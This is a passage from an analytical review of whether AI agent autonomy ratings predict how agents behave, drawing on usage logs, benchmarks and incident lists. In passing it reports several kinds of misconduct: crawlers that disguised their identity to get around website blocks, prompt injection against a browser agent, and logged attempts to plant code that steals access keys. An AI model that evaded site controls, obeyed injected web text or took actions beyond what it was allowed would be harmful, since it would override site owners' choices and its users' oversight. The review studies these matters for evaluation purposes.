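The Autonomous Agency Scale has the same weakness more severely, because one person scored all seven dimensions of every product. The AI Agent Index is partly protected because its coders mostly handled fields rather than products, so the person who rated a product's autonomy did not necessarily assess its safety. Ali and colleagues recommend that future comparisons use separate evidence for each dimension, and either separate scoring sessions or small panels of specialists.

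### What a proper comparison would need

Two products provide almost no evidence about convergent validity, because two unrelated scales would put them in the same order half the time if there were no ties. Adding Manus would help little, since unrelated scales would still rank all three products in the same order one time in six. The overlap shows that the answer can depend on which part of a scale a researcher uses, since Claude Code and ChatGPT change places between the in-use and idle scores.

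A proper test would cover at least 30 products, from simple chatbots to unattended workflows, each with a fixed version, date and configuration. Each scale would have its own group of at least three coders, so that a coder's rating on one scale could not influence their rating on another. The coders would have no ties to the developers, work independently and keep their individual scores. They would all receive the same documents and logs of planned trials. The trials would include a period with every trigger switched off, because coders cannot tell from documents alone what a product does when nothing prompts it.

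The researchers would state beforehand which scales should agree. The L1 to L5 ratings should correlate strongly with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels and with Porter and colleagues' scale for independence from intervention, because all three concern how much a system depends on people. They should correlate less with the idle scores, and hardly at all with something like ease of use. If everything correlated strongly, a halo effect would be more likely than convergent validity. Some coders on each scale should work only from the trial logs, so that errors in the shared documents are not mistaken for agreement between scales.

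Reliability limits how closely two scales can match. If their errors are unrelated, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two scales with reliabilities of 0.6 would correlate at only about 0.6 even if they measured exactly the same property. A researcher would need several coders for each scale to tell whether a correlation of 0.6 arose because the scales measured different properties or because the coding was careless.

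Even 30 products would give only a rough estimate of how closely two scales agree. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.79 with 30 products, and still about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100. Three coders rating 100 products on four scales would have to make 1,200 ratings, so a team with limited money might do better to start with 30 products and the two scales it most needs to compare.

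## Do the ratings predict what systems do?

Even if every scale gave a product the same level, that level might predict the product's behavior poorly. Predictive validity is how well ratings forecast something that researchers measure separately. An agency rating could forecast how long a system runs without input, how often users step in, which actions it takes unasked, or how often harm follows. A rating that forecasts one of these may not forecast the others. For example, a rating that forecasts run length may not forecast harm, because an agent can spend all night on a harmless report or delete the wrong folder within a second.

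A level that describes how much autonomy a system is permitted also doesn't necessarily predict how much it has in use. A company can buy an L5 agent and have someone check every result afterwards, or buy an L4 agent whose users approve every request without reading it. The level describes the product correctly in both cases, but how much autonomy the agent has in use depends on the customer.

No published study appears to have rated a set of agents for agency and then compared the ratings with how the agents behaved. Presgraves observed one system for about eleven months, but used those observations to set its scores, so they cannot also serve as a test. Naik and colleagues come closest to planning a test, though their stripes measure engineering maturity rather than agency. They predict that, among agents with similar tasks, those with higher scores will fail less often when evaluators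 inject tool and network faults. They also predict that agents that miss the scheme's safety requirements will commit more violations under authorised attack than agents with similar scores that meet them.

Naik and colleagues also set a minimum effect for each prediction, a correlation of 0.3 for the first and a difference of 10 percentage points for the second, but they have not tested either one. They list no evidence for the final step, from a level to a decision about an agent, and have no study of it planned. Agency ratings have the same gaps, and their developers have published no comparable predictions that a test could refute.

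### Autonomy measured from completed workflows

Researchers can also calculate autonomy from an agent's work instead of asking coders to rate it. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, studied 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and collected the available records of agents attempting them. An automated procedure grouped the low-level actions in each record, such as mouse clicks, into steps with a recognisable goal, such as adjusting the fonts in a presentation. The complexity of a task is the number of its most detailed steps. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold:

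Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Here SR(k) is the share of tasks of complexity k that the agent completes, and H is the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 76% of three-step tasks and 82% of four-step tasks. With a threshold of 80%, its autonomy is 4, although it misses the threshold on three-step tasks. With a threshold of 90%, its autonomy is 1. Two evaluators with identical records could therefore report very different autonomy scores if they chose different thresholds.

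To check the complexity measure, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels. The model judged the supposedly harder task to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the ordering is meaningful, but the model's judgment did not match it in about one comparison in six.

Agents succeeded much less often as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where they performed best. In most fields of work, few tasks had a complexity above 6, so the records contain little evidence about longer jobs. The benchmarks also concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. The benchmarks are therefore a weak basis for judging the business platforms that make up 13 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index.

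This measure covers what an agent can complete alone, while the L1 to L5 ratings describe the role a product leaves to its user, so the measure cannot validate the ratings. For example, an L5 workflow may run unattended but consist of three trivial steps. Lassiter and Bent object that most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks in this way, and argue that evaluators should also measure how much user involvement an agent requests. If the measure and the ratings did correlate across products, it would probably be because developers give more capable agents more freedom.

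### Forecasts that researchers have tested

Researchers have tested whether benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores, which should be easier than predicting what systems do from expert ratings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares public and hidden rankings from a 149-team competition for agents that do industrial maintenance work. Among teams with both rankings, the correlation was 0.69 on the planning track (20 teams) and −0.13 on the execution track (13 teams, 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45).

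The execution result is compatible with a moderate positive relationship, a strong negative one or none, and Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive. The planning result is better evidence that rankings carry over from public to hidden scores, although the hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. The 20 planning teams also shared only eight different public scores, so many were tied. Ratings on a five-level scale would also produce many ties.

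Both of the competition's rankings came from running agents on related tasks. Predicting customers' behaviour from a help page is harder, because the coder has not observed those customers. On the other hand, competitors may tune their agents to a public leaderboard, which would weaken its link with hidden results, while companies so far have little reason to tune products to an autonomy level.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses records of past work to forecast how often a simulated agent will act correctly. The agent learned from the earliest 80% of cases in a business process log and then handled the remaining 20%. The forecast for each situation is the estimated probability of the most likely next action. Under one rule for when the agent must hand over to a person, 67.5% of its autonomous steps were forecast to be correct, and 63.7% were.

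That is close, but the forecast used detailed records of the process in which the agent would work, which someone rating a commercial product rarely has. The agent was also simulated. The share of cases completed correctly with no human involvement was well below the share that ran without triggering a handover, so treating autonomy as success would count some cases that went wrong.

### What usage logs record

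The best public evidence about how autonomously AI systems act in practice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses records from Claude Code and from other companies' software that calls Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the main unit of analysis is a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

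| Measure | Result for Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, around 9% for more experienced users |
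| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December |

The AI Agent Index rates Claude Code L1 to L4, and these figures fit that range. But nobody could have predicted from the rating that half of all turns end within about 45 seconds. A single rating for a product also cannot explain differences between its users, such as experienced users switching on full auto-approve twice as often as new ones.

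The longest turns nearly doubled in about three months. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the product or given it bigger jobs. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a model that does the same work faster would appear less autonomous.

Interruptions are even harder to interpret. New users mostly approve actions one at a time, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong. More autonomy came with more interruptions, so a researcher who assumed that autonomous agents are interrupted less would have concluded that systems with higher ratings acted less autonomously. Counting approvals as well might have reversed that result.

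The evidence is also mixed for the prediction that complex goals reduce human involvement. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In other companies' software, however, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and only 67% for highly complex ones.

Claude Code's reasons for stopping loosely resemble the behavior expected at different autonomy levels. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%, which resembles the consultation expected at L3. It stopped for missing credentials or access in 12% and for approval in 11%, which is closer to L4. A language model assigned these reasons, and Anthropic did not convert them into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test that would make a similar conversion, using a log the user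 keeps during the evaluation.

Anthropic could see individual tool calls from other companies' software but not whole sessions. It had Claude score the autonomy and risk of 998,481 calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Some groups scored high on both, such as attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys (8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk), though Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests.

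These scores are also ratings, and the risk scores do not record whether harm followed. Claude used its general judgment instead of fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic could not tell whether, for instance, a financial trade that an agent ordered took place. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but a rare irreversible action can still cause serious harm.

Anthropic describes autonomy as a feature of a deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product. If so, a product rating could predict only part of it. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The additional sessions make the estimates for Claude Code more precise, but the data still cover only one product. To learn whether ratings predict differences between products, researchers would need comparable logs from many companies,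 and few companies publish any.

### Conduct that departed from documentation

Ratings and index entries can also repeat errors in the documentation they rely on. Corral, Singhal and colleagues at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare described such a case in August 2025, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They report that crawlers from Perplexity, the maker of Comet, first identified themselves openly. When a website blocked them, the crawlers appeared to change their stated identity and network, and they ignored or did not fetch the site's robots.txt file.

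Neowin's *Perplexity's stealth crawlers exposed in new Cloudflare report* says Cloudflare investigated after customers complained that Perplexity was still reaching pages they had blocked. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), a summary of Cloudflare's findings, gives 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones, so about 11% to 23% of the requests were undeclared. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but it also had direct access to the traffic.

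A coder who read Perplexity's published list of crawler names would have learned the names most of its requests used. A short test on an ordinary website would probably have matched that list, because the undeclared crawlers appeared only after a website blocked the declared ones. To find them, a tester would have needed to set up a website, block the declared crawlers and watch for other visitors.

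This case is evidence against relying on documentation to judge how a system behaves on the web, but it does not test Comet's L4 to L5 rating, because the crawlers fetched pages for Perplexity's answer engine and an autonomy level does not cover whether software identifies itself. The closest case involving Comet itself is a dispute with Amazon. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because the browser did not identify itself as an agent.

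Comet's rating, too, may no longer match its documentation. The AI Agent Index rates Comet L4 to L5 because users had little chance to take over or give feedback. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, Perplexity introduced a prompt in November 2025 that lets users browse for themselves, allow Comet to act once, or authorise it to act automatically. The Index describes products as of the end of December, but the coder may have tried an earlier version. Both accounts may also be right, since permission to start a task is different from control during it. Someone using the rating to predict whether Comet would ask for permission would need to know which explanation is correct.

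### Incidents in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 products. These reports could in principle give an early indication of whether more autonomous products cause more problems.

| Type of product | Products | With an incident or concern | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 3 (25%) | Claude Code, ChatGPT, Manus |
| Browser | 5 | 2 (40%) | Comet, Opera Neon |
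| Enterprise | 13 | 3 (23%) | Gemini Enterprise, Copilot Studio, ServiceNow AI Agents |

Browser agents have the highest rate of documented incidents, and Staufer and colleagues write that incidents concentrate there. But six of the eight products with incidents are in other groups. If eight of the 30 products were picked at random, they would include at least two of the five browser agents about 40% of the time.

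Whether an individual product appears on the list does not closely track its autonomy rating either. ChatGPT, at L1 to L2, is on the list, while ChatGPT Agent, at L2 to L4, and HubSpot's Breeze, at L5 once deployed, are not. The list also mixes different kinds of event. Claude Code's entry records a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers misused the product. Comet's entry concerns prompt injection, a weakness researchers had demonstrated, in which text on a web page can act as an instruction to the agent. A count that treats these as equal is a poor measure of how often harm followed.

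Popularity would distort the comparison even if every incident were alike. Suppose one agent does ten million tasks a year and causes one incident per million, while another does 100,000 tasks and causes five per million. The first would cause about ten incidents a year. The second has five times the incident rate, yet it would have a 61% chance of causing none. The Index includes products partly because many people search for them, but it has no figures for tasks completed, so nobody can calculate incident rates from it.

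Uneven attention from researchers causes a similar problem. Security researchers are likely to examine new and prominent products, especially browser agents, where they expect to find prompt injection. The reports about Comet that Staufer and colleagues cite come from Brave, which makes a competing browser, and LayerX, a security company. Eighteen of the 30 products have programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, which can reveal weaknesses that would stay hidden in products without one. A product may therefore have no recorded incidents because it is safe or because nobody has examined it.

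The coders' knowledge could make autonomy and incidents appear linked when they are not. A coder who had read about attacks on Comet might be more likely to see it as an agent that acts without control. Dividing the work by field reduces this risk, but all seven coders could read the same news.

Incidents can also change the product. ICAI describes Comet's new permission prompt as a response to security concerns. If companies add approval steps after an attack, the products with the worst records could end up with lower autonomy levels. A researcher would then find that lower autonomy goes with more harm, even if higher autonomy had caused that harm.

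The incidents took place in 2025 and the ratings describe products at the end of that year, so the timing alone rules out a test of prediction. Incidents from 2026 would be more suitable, provided that researchers also recorded how much people used each product and when its settings changed.

### How much 30 products can establish

With usage data for all 30 products, a test could still easily miss a real relationship. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. For a correlation, the usual requirement of 80% power and a 5% significance level gives

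atanh(r) = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3)

where atanh is a standard transformation of the correlation r, and n is the number of products. With 30 products, the right-hand side is 0.54 and r is about 0.49. A weaker correlation would more often escape detection than the study's designers would normally accept.

Measurement error makes the task harder. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose that the true correlation between autonomy and some behaviour is 0.5, which would be large for a practical forecast. If the rating's reliability is 0.64 and the behavioural measure's is 0.8, the expected result is

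0.5 × √(0.64 × 0.8) = 0.36

The 0.64 is the pooled kappa from Cihon and colleagues, which is only a stand-in for the reliability in this formula. The 0.8 is an assumption that a fifth of the variation in measured behaviour came from chance, such as which users and tasks happened to be in the sample.

A study of 30 products would detect an observed correlation of 0.36 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 59 products, roughly twice the size of the Index. With 30 products, the true correlation would need to be about 0.69 for the study to have 80% power. A null result from the existing Index would therefore be weak evidence that the ratings fail to predict behaviour.

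Differences in incidents would be harder to detect, because each product either has had one or has not. *The AI Agent Index* counts 13 products at what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, which leaves 17 others. With groups this small, a study could reliably detect only a very large difference. If 10% of the others had incidents, about 55% of the frontier group would need to have them for the study to reach 80% power.

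A small study that tries many comparisons can also find a relationship by chance. A researcher could test run length, interventions, unasked actions and harm against both the lower and upper ends of each product's range, for a total of eight tests. If no relationship existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 34%. The researcher would need to name the main comparison beforehand, as Naik and colleagues do for their predictions.

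These calculations also assume that the products are independent, but five of the 30 come from OpenAI. The Index's narrowed spread of autonomy levels also makes any relationship harder to detect. Millions of extra Claude Code sessions would not help with either problem, because Claude Code counts as one observation in these calculations.

### Exposure or forecast

Someone who uses the ratings could reply that a level describes exposure and isn't meant to predict incidents. An L5 rating means that nobody can step in if the agent makes a mistake, which is worth knowing even if the agent has never made one. On this view, the rating is useful even if L5 products don't cause more incidents, just as fire exits matter once a fire has started even though they don't prevent fires.

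Some official definitions fit this view better than others. In a passage quoted by Cihon and colleagues, the EU's AI Act describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with an ability to operate without intervention. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST defines a fully autonomous system as one that should be able to complete its mission, within set limits, without human help. This adds an expectation of success, which evidence can refute.

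The defence is valid within limits, but the ratings still need testing. A claim that users cannot intervene is about the product, so an evaluator can check it by trying to intervene. The defence also applies only when a description is enough, and many of the proposed uses require more.

| Use | Question the user needs to answer | Is a description of exposure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Banning unattended payments | Can anyone switch off approval? | Yes, if the rating covers every available setting |
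| Deciding liability after a mistake | Could the user have intervened on that occasion? | Partly, but a log of the run is better evidence |
| Planning staff time | How often will people need to step in? | No |
| Setting an insurance premium | How often will losses occur, and how large will they be? | No |
| Stricter rules for higher levels | Do higher levels lead to more harm, or worse harm? | Only for the part of the harm that intervention would prevent |

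A team whose use of Claude Code produces 1,000 turns a day could expect about 50 interruptions a day at the rate for new users and about 90 at the rate for experienced ones. The product is rated L1 to L4 in both cases, so a manager planning staffing would learn more from a week's trial than from the rating.

Whether the ratings can support rules that become stricter at higher levels depends on how often agents err and how well people catch the errors. Suppose an L5 agent pays 1,000 invoices without approval and gets one wrong. An L4 agent prepares the same 1,000 payments and gets 20 wrong, and the employee who approves them catches 18. Two wrong payments then go out from the L4 agent and one from the L5 agent. If the employee caught all 20, the L5 agent would have more wrong payments than the L4 agent. A regulator who relied on the level alone would assume that approvers are attentive and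 that agents at different levels are about equally accurate.

Anthropic uses its logs to argue against rules that require approval of every action, which it says "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its evidence is that experienced users replace approvals with monitoring and interrupt more often. But the logs do not show that those interruptions caught the mistakes approvals would have caught, and Anthropic has an interest in avoiding such rules. Between August and December, its staff intervened less and success on their hardest tasks doubled, but the product also improved over those months. How approvals affect harm is still an open empirical question, and the most important one for a rule based on L4 and L5.

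Buyers may also read a rating as a forecast of what a system will do, even if its makers don't intend it as one. AI Agent Store, a commercial directory, gives Comet 77 out of 100 for autonomy. It fairly describes the number as subjective and "not a measured success rate", but a score out of 100 on a shopping page encourages customers to expect that a product with 77 will get more done alone than one with 60. The directory offers no measurements to support that expectation.
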